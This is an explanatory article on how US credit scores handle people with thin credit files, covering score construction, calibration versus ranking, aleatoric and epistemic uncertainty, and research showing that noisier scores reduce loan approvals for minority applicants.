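# Overconfident automated decisions about people with little data: evidence from consumer lending

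## Thin credit files and how a score is made from them

Most consumer lenders in the United States look at a credit score before they grant a loan or set its price. The score is a three-digit number that ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt. A statistical model computes it from the person's credit file, the record of past borrowing that a credit bureau keeps. A file with few accounts or a short history, such as a single card opened a few months ago, is called a thin file. People with thin files often receive the same kind of three-digit score as people with thirty years of mortgages and cards, and a lender cannot tell from the score how much data it is based on.

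Automated systems also make decisions about people with little recorded history outside lending. Lending is easier to study than most of these other settings because credit bureaus keep recording each month whether borrowers pay, so researchers can compare predictions with outcomes.

### What a credit file contains

Three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep most US credit files, and lenders supply the contents. According to *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* (2024), by Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, tens of thousands of firms send the bureaus monthly reports on their customers, mostly by choice, though the law requires firms to report federal student loans. Firms that report must meet legal standards of accuracy, but they may report to only one bureau or leave some fields blank. Some lenders withhold the amounts their customers actually pay, to keep competitors from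 learning which accounts are profitable.

A credit file lists a person's credit accounts with their balances and repayment records, debts in collection, bankruptcies and other public records, and the inquiries that lenders make when the person applies for credit. Credit bureaus must remove most negative entries after seven years. Income and savings do not appear, nor do most "buy now, pay later" loans, pawnshop loans, or loans from family and friends. Rent and utility bills rarely appear. A person who has managed money for decades can therefore still have a thin file.

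When a credit bureau cannot match a newly reported account to a known person, it opens a separate "fragment" file. This happens most with people who move often or have common names. One person may then have two files, each showing less than their full credit history.

### From the file to three digits

The two dominant brands of credit score are FICO, from the company of the same name, and VantageScore, which the three bureaus own jointly. Both predict default, which usually means a payment 90 or more days late at some point in the next 24 months. Suppose a borrower has card payments due on the first of each month and stops paying in January. By April 1 the January payment is 90 days late, and the model's builders count this as a default. If the borrower catches up in March, they do not count a default.

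Default rates vary widely between datasets, even under the same definition of default. *Predicting Consumer Default* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2019) found that about 34% of people in Experian files from 2004 to 2015 had a 90-day delinquency within two years. VantageScore's *Unlocking the Future of Credit Scoring* (2025) reports a rate of 5.6% in the 2021 to 2023 files used to build the company's newest model. The financial crisis can explain only part of the gap, so the two studies probably also differ in whom or what they count.

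To build a score, modelers take old credit files and look up who defaulted afterwards. They then fit a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each attribute of the file by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the number of people who repay for every one who defaults. According to the marketing material that Albanesi and Vamossy cite, payment history explains about 35% of the variation in scores, amounts owed 30%, length of history 15%, and new credit and the mix of account types 10% each.

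The last step stretches the log-odds onto a familiar range, typically 300 to 850. FICO and VantageScore keep their exact formulas secret, but Sinay, Jiang and Jennings (2025), in *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores*, published the scale they used on one lender dataset. They fixed a score of 650 at odds of 4.7 and let every 30 points double the odds:

score = 650 + (30 ÷ ln 2) × (ln(odds) − ln(4.7))

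Take an applicant with a predicted default risk of 10%. Nine such people repay for each one who defaults, so the odds are 9. The logarithm of 9 is 2.197 and that of 4.7 is 1.548, a difference of 0.650. Multiplying by 30 ÷ 0.693, or 43.3, gives 28 points, and the applicant's score is 678. (The paper's definition of default is stricter than the usual one: 60 days late within 18 months, or a loan that the lender has written off.)

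Because the scale is logarithmic, the same gain in points changes the predicted risk by different amounts depending on the starting score. A move from 620 to 650 lowers it from 30% to about 17.5%, while a move from 710 to 740 lowers it from 5% to 2.6%.

The equation uses only the odds. If the model gives two applicants a predicted risk of 10%, both score 678, even if one prediction is based on 300 monthly payments and the other on seven. The applicants may also match on some of the attributes used to predict the odds, such as having zero late payments, though length of history partly separates them. VantageScore's *Lender FAQs* also describe separate scorecards, in effect separate sets of weights, for people with limited histories. Accounting for length of history and using separate scorecards may improve the predicted risk, but neither gives the lender a second number for how uncertain the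 prediction is.

### No file, no score, or a thin file

People with little credit data fall into several groups, which writers on credit access often conflate. The usual terms come from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, where Brevoort, Grimm and Kambara (2015), in *Data Point*, made the first careful count. A person with no credit record at a nationwide bureau is credit invisible. Others have a record that a given model will not score because it is either stale (no recently reported activity) or insufficient (too few accounts, or accounts that are too new). Another group has thin files that do receive scores, so counts of the unscored exclude them.

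Each company that sells credit scores sets its own line between an unscored file and a thin one. FICO requires at least one account that has been open for six months and at least one that a lender has reported on within the past six months, according to its *Introduction to Credit Scoring*. A single account can meet both conditions, according to myFICO's *What are the minimum requirements for a FICO® Score?*. VantageScore has no six-month rule, and its website lists a minimum of one month of history for version 4.0. Version 5.0, which VantageScore (2026) released in July, can score some people with no credit accounts on file.

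FICO chooses not to score records that fall below its minimum because, it argues, models that rely only on sparse or outdated records predict less reliably. It counts about 2.5 million people whose accounts are too new and 16.2 million whose records are stale. About 7.4 million of the stale group are "credit retired", with a median age of 73 and mostly good records, and simply stopped borrowing. The other 8.8 million have a median age of 43 and appear to have lost access to credit after financial trouble. When FICO built a test score with looser requirements, it estimated that 94% of these 8.8 million people would score 620 or less.

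FICO and VantageScore compete, and each has a commercial reason to favor its own rule. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York is more disinterested. Its *Methodology Update* (Haughwout, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 33 million more people had scores after VantageScore 4.0 replaced an older Equifax score in the bank's data. Of these, 83% scored below 660, and the bank expects the immediate effect on their access to credit to be limited. VantageScore emphasizes that more than 10 million of its newly scored people reach 620, which might qualify them for a mortgage. Both statements can be true, since many people may score between 620 and 660.

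The choice of rule matters in mortgages. VantageScore 4.0 is already eligible for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies at the center of the US mortgage market. FICO's newer model, 10T, was still awaiting adoption by the two companies in September 2026 (Sinnock, 2026, *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore*).

"Thin" has no standard cut-off either. VantageScore's 2025 paper uses it for people with at most two accounts, open or closed. They made up 7% of its sample of 15 million files, or about a million people, and 9% of them defaulted, against 5% of people with fuller files. The main difficulty in scoring this group is therefore probably how little each file contains, rather than a lack of similar people to learn from.

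### How 26 million became 13.5 million

In June 2025, the CFPB roughly halved its 2015 estimate that 26 million American adults were credit invisible in 2010. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) gives new counts for 2010 and the first counts for 2020. Articles on credit access still repeat the 2015 estimate.

| Share of US adults | Dec. 2010, as first published | Dec. 2010, corrected | Dec. 2020 |
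|---|---|---|---|
| Scored, including thin files | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Unscored, stale | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Unscored, insufficient | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Credit invisible | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

The error arose because Brevoort and colleagues subtracted the number of adults with a file at one bureau from the number of adults in the census, so they counted anyone whose file was missing from the bureau's data as credit invisible. After publication, the CFPB discovered that its data had left out files holding only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. The new count uses a different sample that includes these files. It also counts people whose files contain only lenders' inquiries as credit invisible, because inquiries show no history of using credit. On the old data, that change alone would have raised the invisible share from 11.0% to 12.0%. Including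 the missing files lowered the share by much more, and the new figure is 5.8%, or 13.5 million people.

Few of the recovered files could be scored, so most of their owners moved from "invisible" to "unscored". The revised share of adults without a score in 2010 was a little over 18%, instead of 19%. By December 2020 it had fallen to about 12.5%, made up of 7.0 million people with no credit record and some 25 million whose records the model could not score. American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was* swapped the old and new unscored figures for 2010, which makes that group seem to have grown over the decade, when it shrank from 12.7% of adults to 9.8%.

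The 2020 figure for credit invisibles is still a small difference between two large numbers. If the CFPB had miscounted people with files by 1%, its estimate would be off by about 2.5 million, more than a third of the total. Fragment files make such a miscount easy. Before cleaning, the 2010 data implied 236 million files for 235 million adults, which would mean that nobody was credit invisible. The CFPB removes likely fragments by discarding files that disappear within four years, so it needed data from December 2024 to count the files that existed in December 2020.

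### Ranking people and getting the odds right

A lender needs a credit score to do two separate things well, and one is to rank borrowers by risk. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter is ranked as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a model assigns risks of 30% and 12% to two people who later default, and 20%, 8% and 5% to three who repay. Of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, the model ranks five correctly and misses only the pair where the defaulter has a risk of 12% and the repayer 20%. Its AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Albanesi and Vamossy report an AUC above 0.92 for their model on Experian data.

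A model is calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 10% risk of default, about 10% default. If 36 of 200 such people default, rather than the expected 20 or so, the model has understated the group's risk.

A model can rank applicants well and still be badly calibrated. Sinay and colleagues converted the same predictions into scores twice, once with a straight line and once with a curve. Both conversions kept applicants in the same order, apart from ties due to rounding. Near a score of 650, where the target was 4.7 repayers per defaulter, the straight line produced 6.6 and the curve 4.3, or default rates of about 13% and 19%. Calibration also changes with the economy. VantageScore reports that people scoring between 621 and 640 in March 2020 had a default risk 55% lower than people in the same band in March 2009. Gibbs and colleagues advise reading scores as a ranking because, they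 note, the ranking of consumers stays fairly stable over the business cycle.

The opposite failure is easier to miss. In this example, a lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 will default, and approves anyone with a predicted risk below 5%. Every model in the table below is perfectly calibrated.

| Model's predictions | AUC | Good payers refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for all 1,000 | 0.50 | 900 |
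| 4% for 500 people, 16% for 500 | 0.67 | 420 |
| 2.5% for 800 people, 40% for 200 | 0.83 | 120 |

The model in the top row gives everyone the group average, which is correct for the group as a whole but useless for choosing among its members. All three models would pass a calibration check, but with this one the lender turns away all 900 people who would have repaid.

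## What it means for a model to be overconfident about one person

Some people would call a model overconfident if it predicts a 10% risk for everyone, even though it can pass a calibration check. Others use the word for predictions that are wrong on average, for predictions that would change if someone retrained the model, or for lenders who treat a rough score as exact. These are four different failures, and fixing one often does not fix the others.

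### Four failures with one name

A miscalibrated model's predictions for a group are too high or too low on average. Once the lender has seen enough outcomes, it can correct the error by lowering or raising the predictions.

A model can also be right on average while lumping together people whose risks differ. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, give the example of a model that predicts heads with a probability of 50%. If the coin is fair, no model could do better. But if the model can't distinguish two coins with opposite biases, 50% is right on average across the two but wrong for each. This error is called grouping loss. It is hard to measure because researchers see only outcomes, not the true probabilities. *Beyond calibration* (2022) estimated it for image and language models and found that a calibrated model can still be overconfident about some groups and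 underconfident about others.

A prediction is unstable if training on a different sample would have changed it. Suppose a lender estimates the default risk of an unusual kind of applicant from 20 similar borrowers, and the true default rate for that kind is 10%. A sample of 20 could easily contain no defaults or four, which would make the prediction 0% or 20%.

Finally, a model's scores can predict risk well for one applicant and only roughly for another. A lender who treats both scores as equally exact is overconfident, however good the model is.

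| Failure | What is wrong | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Predictions for a group are off on average | Adjusting predictions to observed default rates |
| Lumping | One prediction covers people with different risks | More facts about each person |
| Instability | Another training sample would change the prediction | More training examples |
| Misread noise | The lender treats a rough score as exact | Weighting the score by its reliability |

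Miscalibration is easy to miss in a summary figure. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) tested a scoring model on loan data from Zindi, a platform for data-science competitions. Borrowers with thin files made up a third of the test set. The model's AUC was 0.840 for them and 0.869 for all borrowers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study also reports that calibration held up, citing an average gap between predicted and actual default rates of 2.8 percentage points for thin-file borrowers and 2.4 for all borrowers. But only 2.4% of the thin-file group defaulted, against 14.1% of all borrowers. A model that predicted zero risk for everyone in the thin-file group would have had a gap of 2.4 points, slightly smaller than the real model's.

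### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning researchers usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however many training examples the model has, because the facts it sees don't fully determine the outcome. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more training examples reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word.

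A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty produced it. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, a person who is sure that a coin is fair and a person who thinks every possible bias is equally likely both give heads a 50% probability.

Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, tie the two kinds to a standard formula in statistics. Let x be the facts in an applicant's file, y the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) and ŷ the predicted risk. Then, averaged over outcomes and over possible training samples,

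expected squared error = Var(y | x) + Var(ŷ | x) + bias²

Var(y | x), the aleatoric part, is the variation in outcomes among people with the same file. Var(ŷ | x) is the variation in the prediction for that file from one training sample to the next. The bias is the gap between the model's average prediction for that file and the actual default rate of people who have it. Gruber and colleagues count both Var(ŷ | x) and the bias as epistemic.

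Two of the four failures have their own terms in the formula. Instability is Var(ŷ | x), and miscalibration appears as bias. Lumping is included in Var(y | x), along with ordinary bad luck such as illness or a lost job.

### A thousand applicants with the same file

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 applicants have identical, nearly empty credit files. Half have a true default risk of 2% and half have a risk of 18%, but the lender cannot tell from the files who is in which half. The lender's model has learned from 1,000 earlier borrowers with the same files and the same mix of risks, of whom 100 defaulted. It therefore predicts 10% for everyone, which is 8 percentage points away from each applicant's true risk.

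The model is calibrated, since about 100 of the new applicants would default too. Its prediction is also stable. The standard error of a 10% rate estimated from 1,000 borrowers is

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 1,000) = 0.00949

or about 0.9 percentage points. If the lender retrained the model on fresh samples of the same size, about 95% of the predictions would fall between 8% and 12%. Yet 10% is 8 points too high for half of the applicants and 8 points too low for the other half, so the model is wrong about everyone. With 100,000 earlier borrowers, the standard error would shrink to about 0.09 points and the error about each applicant would still be 8.

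Gruber and colleagues show how to split Var(y | x) when a file lacks a relevant fact. It equals the average variance that would remain if the lender had the fact, plus the average squared error from not having it. Here the sum is

0.0900 = 0.0836 + 0.0064

The total, 0.0900, is 0.10 × 0.90, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a 10% chance. The 0.0836 is the average of 0.02 × 0.98 and 0.18 × 0.82, and the 0.0064 is the square of 0.08. The missing fact accounts for only 7% of the variance, because most defaults would be hard to foresee even with a full history. But that 7% is about 70 times the variance from the limited training sample, 0.00009.

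The lender could not discover the mix by watching who defaults, because about 100 of the 1,000 applicants would also default if everyone had a 10% risk. Two loans to each person would reveal more. If a person's two outcomes are independent given their risk, about 16 people in the mixed pool would default on both loans, compared with about 10 if everyone had a 10% risk. For this reason, Johnson and colleagues base their method on pairs of outcomes. Lenders would struggle to copy it, since someone who loses a job may stop paying both loans at once.

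An applicant's "true risk" depends on which facts are known. Gruber and colleagues note that a die roll is pure chance to a gambler but would be predictable to someone who had measured every force on the die. With enough facts, each applicant's risk might likewise approach 0% or 100%. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) makes a related point about groups: for any imperfect model, one can define a group that contains only the people it got wrong, and the model will be miscalibrated for that group. A claim that a prediction is wrong about someone therefore needs a stated standard. In this example, the standard is the risk that a full credit history would reveal. The lender already has such histories for many of its other applicants.

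### Why a missing history usually counts as aleatoric

Nearly all the uncertainty in the example is aleatoric by the usual definitions, meaning that more training examples with the same recorded facts would not reduce it. The lender might still reduce it by collecting other facts, although the word "aleatoric" suggests chance that nobody can remove. Data on more past borrowers would make the model's estimate of 10% more exact, but the lender needs another kind of information about each person to separate the 2% applicants from the 18% applicants.

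Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes of cases that overlap when a model uses one feature but separate cleanly when it uses two. They conclude that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" depend on the setting. A model with more features also needs more examples to learn from, so adding features tends to raise epistemic uncertainty as it lowers aleatoric uncertainty.

More facts reduce aleatoric uncertainty only on average, and in a particular case they can increase it. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, gives the example of a 1,000-square-foot apartment on sale for $10 million. A sale looks almost impossible until the buyer learns that the apartment is a Park Avenue penthouse, which makes the outcome much less certain. Similarly, if new facts about an applicant raise the estimated risk from 10% to 18%, the outcome becomes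 harder to predict, and its variance rises from 0.09 to about 0.15.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic can also depend on how the modeler arranges the data. *JUCAL* gives the example of hospital patients who are measured repeatedly. If each patient is one training example, further measurements are additional facts about that patient and reduce aleatoric uncertainty. If each measurement is a training example, the same measurements reduce epistemic uncertainty. Credit scores usually treat each borrower as one example, so the uncertainty due to a borrower's missing months of loan payments counts as aleatoric.

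Researchers disagree about how to define aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes two schools. One calls uncertainty aleatoric if it remains under the best model of a chosen type. The other uses the word only for uncertainty that no model could remove, because the data lack the necessary features. The difference doesn't matter for a missing credit history, which is aleatoric under both definitions. Gruber and colleagues point out that the error from lacking a fact looks epistemic to someone who has it, and they doubt that the two kinds of uncertainty can be fully separated.

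Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that more training examples cannot always reduce uncertainty, even when it is epistemic. In Young's construction, every training example comes from one region of the data, where outcomes are fair coin flips. A separate, hidden coin flip has fixed the outcome in a second region. Examples from the first region don't help predict that outcome, however many there are, but a single observation from the second region reveals it. Until then, a model that predicts 50% in the second region passes every calibration check.

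A lender that has always refused people without credit accounts is in a similar position. It could make another million loans to people with long credit histories and still learn little about how the refused applicants would have repaid. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, list uncertainty from such missing feedback as a separate category and argue that it most harms groups that lenders have excluded in the past. The lender with 1,000 identical files, by contrast, has seen plenty of outcomes for people with such files but has too few facts about each applicant.

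*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers have given the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" more meanings than two words can express. It instead defines uncertainty as the loss that a decision-maker expects even after making the best available choice. On this definition, new data are valuable if they reduce that loss.

Suppose the lender earns $40 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $960 on each default, so that it breaks even at a default risk of 4%. If the model predicts a 10% risk for everyone, the lender refuses all 1,000 applicants and earns nothing. A fact that identified the 500 applicants with a 2% risk would let it lend to them at an expected profit of $20 each, or $10,000 in total. Another 100,000 training examples would add no profit, because the prediction would stay close to 10%. If the lender could charge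 enough to break even at a 20% risk, it would approve everyone with or without the extra fact, so the fact would be worth nothing unless the lender used it to set prices.

### How much weight to give a noisy score

Most thin files are not completely uninformative, so the lender has to decide how far to trust the little they contain. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, model this problem for mortgage lenders. In their model, a credit score is a signal equal to the applicant's true log-odds of default plus random noise. The lender starts from the average for the applicant's group and moves toward the signal, by an amount that depends on how reliable the signal is:

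estimate = (h₀ × μ + h × s) ÷ (h₀ + h)

Here μ is the group's average log-odds and s is the signal. The weight h is the signal's precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its noise. The weight h₀ is the prior precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of true log-odds within the group. When members of the group have similar risks, h₀ is high and the average is a good guide to each of them. The formula assumes that the noise and the true log-odds each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). A lender with more evidence, such as the size of the down payment, can add a term for each extra signal.

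Two hypothetical applicants come from groups with the same average log-odds of −2.2 (a risk of about 10%) and the same prior precision of 1. Both have a signal of −4, but the noise in one signal has a standard deviation 2.2 times that of the other. That ratio is Blattner and Nelson's estimate for minority applicants compared with other mortgage applicants. The other numbers are illustrative.

| | Precise signal | Noisy signal |
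|---|---|---|
| Signal (log-odds of default) | −4 | −4 |
| Standard deviation of noise | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Signal precision | 4 | 0.83 |
| Share of weight on the signal | 80% | 45% |
| Estimated log-odds | −3.64 | −3.01 |
| Estimated risk | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| Decision at a 4% cut-off | Approve | Refuse |

A lender who took the signal at face value would read it as a risk of 1.8% and approve both applicants. Weighting moves the estimate toward the group average by 0.36 in log-odds for the precise signal and by 0.99 for the noisy one. (The table converts the estimated log-odds directly into a risk. Averaging the risk over the uncertainty that remains gives slightly higher figures, 2.8% and 5.8%, and the same two decisions.)

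Noise can also help an applicant, because it pulls the estimate toward the group average whether the signal is above or below it. For example, a signal of −1 means a risk of 27% at face value, but the estimate is 22% if the signal is precise and 16% if it is noisy. A lender with a 20% cut-off would refuse the applicant with the precise signal and approve the one with the noisy signal. Noise therefore tends to make lenders refuse good applicants when the group's average risk is above the cut-off, and approve bad ones when it is below.

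The formula applies to a raw signal. A calibrated prediction already includes some of this pull toward the average, because the model learned from actual default rates, so a lender who applied the formula again would count the average twice. But if a lender uses one table to convert everyone's scores into risks, the table reflects the typical amount of noise and corrects too little for applicants with noisier scores. Among people with the same high score, those with noisier scores would then default more often than the table predicts. Blattner and Nelson's simulations show that noise alone can produce this pattern when the groups' underlying risks differ, though observers often attribute it to bias in the score.

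Credit data are unlikely to be equally noisy for all applicants. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) suggests that past discrimination may have left some with noisier or less complete credit histories. In Blattner and Nelson's model, the lender can allow for this because it knows how precise each applicant's score is, or at least how precision differs between groups. An actual lender receives the score without a measure of its precision, and US law forbids it to use minority status as a substitute. It would have to infer the precision from the applicant's credit file, for example from the number and age of the accounts.

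## How much less a score knows about people with short histories

To weight scores by their reliability, a lender has to know how much less reliable they are when a credit file is short. Blattner and Nelson, whose lending model supplied the weighting formula above, made the most detailed US measurements. In the June 2021 version of their paper, they studied how well VantageScore 3.0 predicted default, using TransUnion files on about 50 million people from 2009 to 2017. Credit files don't record race, so TransUnion matched the files to a marketing database of names and addresses, then removed the names before sharing the data.

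### Judging applicants whom lenders refused

Researchers can't see whether a refused applicant would have repaid the mortgage, a problem known as selective labels. If they drop refused applicants from the sample, a score may look more or less accurate than it would among everyone who applied.

Blattner and Nelson used each applicant's other loans as a stand-in. They counted a default if the person fell 90 or more days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line within 24 months of applying for the mortgage. This works for most people, since 91% of refused applicants had some credit account during those two years. (Credit files don't show refusals either. The study infers an application from a mortgage lender's inquiry, and a refusal if no new mortgage appears within three quarters, so people who changed their minds count as refused.)

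Default on another loan is an informative but incomplete stand-in for falling behind on a mortgage. Among approved applicants, 42% of those who defaulted on another loan also fell behind on the mortgage, compared with 4% of those who did not. But about two-thirds of the people who fell behind on their mortgages had not defaulted on another loan.

### How far accuracy falls

VantageScore's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others (0.805 against 0.863), and 9% lower for applicants in the bottom quarter by income than for the rest (0.787 against 0.868). Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so these percentages make the difference look small. The score's margin above 0.5 was 16% smaller for minority applicants and 22% smaller for low-income ones.

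The direction of the gap held up in other tests, but its size varied. When Blattner and Nelson estimated defaults on mortgages instead of other loans, the low-income gap shrank from 8 points to 3 (a point is 0.01 of AUC), while the minority gap stayed near 5. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and took income from a TransUnion estimate based partly on spending and debts in the credit file. Some applicants may therefore be classed as low-income partly because they use little credit. Federal mortgage records, in which applicants state their own race and income, gave a low-income gap of almost 10 points but a minority gap of only 2.5. Those records covered only approved borrowers, among whom Blattner and Nelson expect smaller gaps. Since the income gap did not shrink, the restriction to approved borrowers may not fully explain the different results.

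Accuracy varied more with the number of accounts in an applicant's file. The AUC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with ten to fourteen. This means that when one applicant who defaulted is compared with one who repaid, the score ranks them in the wrong order 28% of the time in the first group and 15% in the second. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. The score was also more accurate for people with longer credit histories and for those with a mortgage on file.

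People with long credit histories can also be hard to score. The AUC was 0.82 for applicants with no past default and 0.72 for those who had once been 90 or more days late. It was also about 0.72 for people with one or two accounts.

A score's AUC depends on how much people's risks differ as well as on how noisy the score is, so a low AUC does not prove that a score is noisy. Suppose a lender knows every applicant's true risk. Ranking applicants by that risk gives an AUC of 0.72 if half have a risk of 2% and half 18%, but only 0.56 if half have a risk of 8% and half 12%. If people with one or two accounts differ less in risk than people with a dozen do, the fall from 0.85 to 0.72 overstates how much noisier their scores are.

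### Poor modeling or poor data

Blattner and Nelson divide a score's error into three parts. Approximation error arises when the formula weighs the facts in the file wrongly, for example because one formula covers two groups for whom the same record means different things. Data error arises when the file lacks facts that would help. Irreducible error would remain even with ideal data. Approximation error is the only one of the three that a modeler can fix without collecting new data about the applicant.

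To measure approximation error, the researchers built their own models from the files of 364,979 mortgage applicants, of whom 23% were from minority groups and 28% had low incomes. The most accurate model used 219 variables and XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The researchers then tried two remedies: training a separate model for each group, and reweighting the training data so that the groups counted equally.

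| AUC | Minority | Non-minority | Gap | Low income | Higher income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore 3.0 | 0.774 | 0.829 | 0.055 | 0.744 | 0.830 | 0.086 |
| XGBoost, one model | 0.840 | 0.887 | 0.047 | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.077 |
| XGBoost, separate models | 0.839 | 0.887 | 0.048 | 0.814 | 0.888 | 0.074 |
| XGBoost, reweighted data | 0.840 | 0.886 | 0.046 | 0.812 | 0.888 | 0.076 |

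XGBoost improved accuracy by 6 or 7 points for every group. It ranked minority applicants more accurately than VantageScore ranked non-minority ones. The comparison favors XGBoost somewhat, since it was trained on mortgage applicants, using the same definition of default as the test, while VantageScore is designed for many kinds of lender. But the gaps between groups narrowed by less than a point, and neither remedy made much further difference.

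XGBoost's ability to infer group membership probably does not explain why it gained so little from separate models. Versions trained to predict low-income and minority status from the credit file reached AUCs of 0.85 and 0.73. But a simple logistic regression, which predicts group membership less well, should then have gained more from separate models, and it gained almost nothing. The separate models also relied on similar variables in similar ways, which suggests that a missed payment or a high balance predicts default about equally well whoever the borrower is.

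In the same experiments, Blattner and Nelson tested whether a shortage of training examples was to blame. When they cut the number of non-minority examples by about 70%, to match the number of minority ones, XGBoost's AUC for non-minority applicants fell only from 0.887 to 0.884. Adding minority applicants to the training data would therefore probably have helped very little, because at this scale the models had too little information about each applicant.

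### What the files contain

Blattner and Nelson next tested how much of the gap comes from the kinds of files each group has. They sorted applicants into nine categories. They called a file thin if it had fewer than nine accounts over the person's lifetime or less than ten years of history, and split thicker files by whether they included a mortgage. They then divided each of these three types by past default: none, at most 60 days late, or 90 or more days late.

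Minority and low-income applicants were more likely to have the kinds of credit files that VantageScore does a poor job of ranking. This difference explained 2.5 points of a 5.4-point gap for minority applicants (46%) and 3.5 points of a 6.6-point gap for low-income applicants (53%).

Short histories were not the main reason for the minority figure. More than half of minority applicants had a past default of 90 or more days, compared with about a third of others. A rough calculation from the published shares and AUCs suggests that differences in past default alone would produce a minority gap of about 1.9 points, while differences in thickness and mortgages alone would produce about 0.7. For low-income applicants, the two effects are closer, at about 1.7 and 1.3 points. (The effects overlap, so they don't add up to the totals above.)

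The rest of the gap appears between applicants with the same category of file and is concentrated in files with no past default. Among thin files without a default, the AUC was 0.827 for non-minority applicants and 0.752 for minority ones. Among thin files with a serious default, it was 0.688 and 0.665, respectively. VantageScore seems to predict first defaults especially poorly for minority or low-income applicants.

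Blattner and Nelson's May 2021 draft attributed part of this remainder to differences in how lenders report defaults. By June they had tested one version of the idea with records from FactorTrust, a credit bureau that covers payday loans. Adding these records to the XGBoost model left the AUC for low-income applicants at 0.814 and the gap at 7.7 points. The paper cites earlier research showing that people who apply for payday loans are often behind on ordinary credit, so the extra records may have repeated information already in their files.

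The June version instead favors irreducible error as the explanation. Studies of earnings find that recessions reduce pay more for minority and low-income workers, so more of their defaults may follow shocks that no credit file could predict. There is little direct evidence for this. In the paper's data, about 5% of minority borrowers with clean files later missed payments, compared with 3% of others, but this shows only that first defaults were more common, not that they were harder to predict.

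The categories are also wide. A "thin" file might hold one account opened six months ago or eight accounts going back nine years. If minority applicants had thinner files within that category, some of the unexplained gap is due to sparse data, and the 46% is too low. Blattner and Nelson also accept that other data, such as bank-account records, might predict these defaults. They have good evidence against approximation error, but how much of the rest is due to missing facts and how much to pure chance remains uncertain.

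### What the noise costs in approvals

To estimate how many people noisy scores exclude, Blattner and Nelson fitted their lending model to the market for refinanced mortgages. The lender in the model sees a credit score and a second signal that represents all other information about the applicant, such as their debts relative to income.

The fitting depends on comparing the average approved borrower with the borderline borrower, the one the lender only just approved. If lenders had no useful information, the two would default equally often. The better the lenders' information, the more often the borderline borrower should default relative to the average one.

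Borderline borrowers are hard to identify, but researchers can estimate their default rate from periods when banks approve more of them. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 requires regulators to examine whether banks lend in poorer neighborhoods, and banks lend more there shortly before an exam. If a bank makes 10 extra loans before an exam and has 3 extra defaults, its borderline borrowers have a default rate of 30%. The estimated rate was 6.9% for borderline minority borrowers, against an average of 5.5%, and 6.3% for borderline non-minority borrowers, against 4.2%. For borderline low-income borrowers it was 13.8%, but with a standard error of 7.9 points, so that estimate is less reliable.

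| | Non-minority | Minority | Higher income | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of true risk | 28.7 | 16.0 | 21.1 | 4.5 |
| Variance of score noise | 0.50 | 2.46 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Approval rate | 54.5% | 37.4% | 53.5% | 35.7% |
| Approval rate if scores were equally precise | 54.5% | 45.4% | 53.5% | 36.5% |

The variances are in squared log-odds, and the ratio of 2.2 in the weighting example above comes from the noise variances for minority and non-minority applicants. Minority applicants' scores are still quite informative. By these estimates, a lender that saw only the score would give it about 87% of the weight for a minority applicant and 98% for a non-minority applicant.

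The noise for low-income applicants is only about 1.2 times as large as for higher-income applicants, although their AUC gap is the wider of the two. In the model, most of that gap comes from their risks being more similar to one another, as in the example with risks of 8% and 12%.

The last row of the table shows the paper's main experiment, which makes the disadvantaged group's scores as precise as the other group's and leaves everyone's true risk unchanged. The approval rate for minority applicants rises by 8 points, and the gap in approval rates falls from 17.1 points to 9.1. More precise scores help lenders avoid bad loans, so they can lower the score they require and still break even. The rate of mistaken refusals falls from 9.7% to 6.0%, and the rate of mistaken approvals falls from 14.1% to 5.1%.

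The paper's main result, that equally precise scores would remove about half the gap in approvals, applies only to minority applicants. For low-income applicants, the gap closes by just 0.8 points. Mistaken approvals of these applicants fall, but mistaken refusals rise from 6.2% to 8.6%, so a more precise score would not necessarily help good payers in every group.

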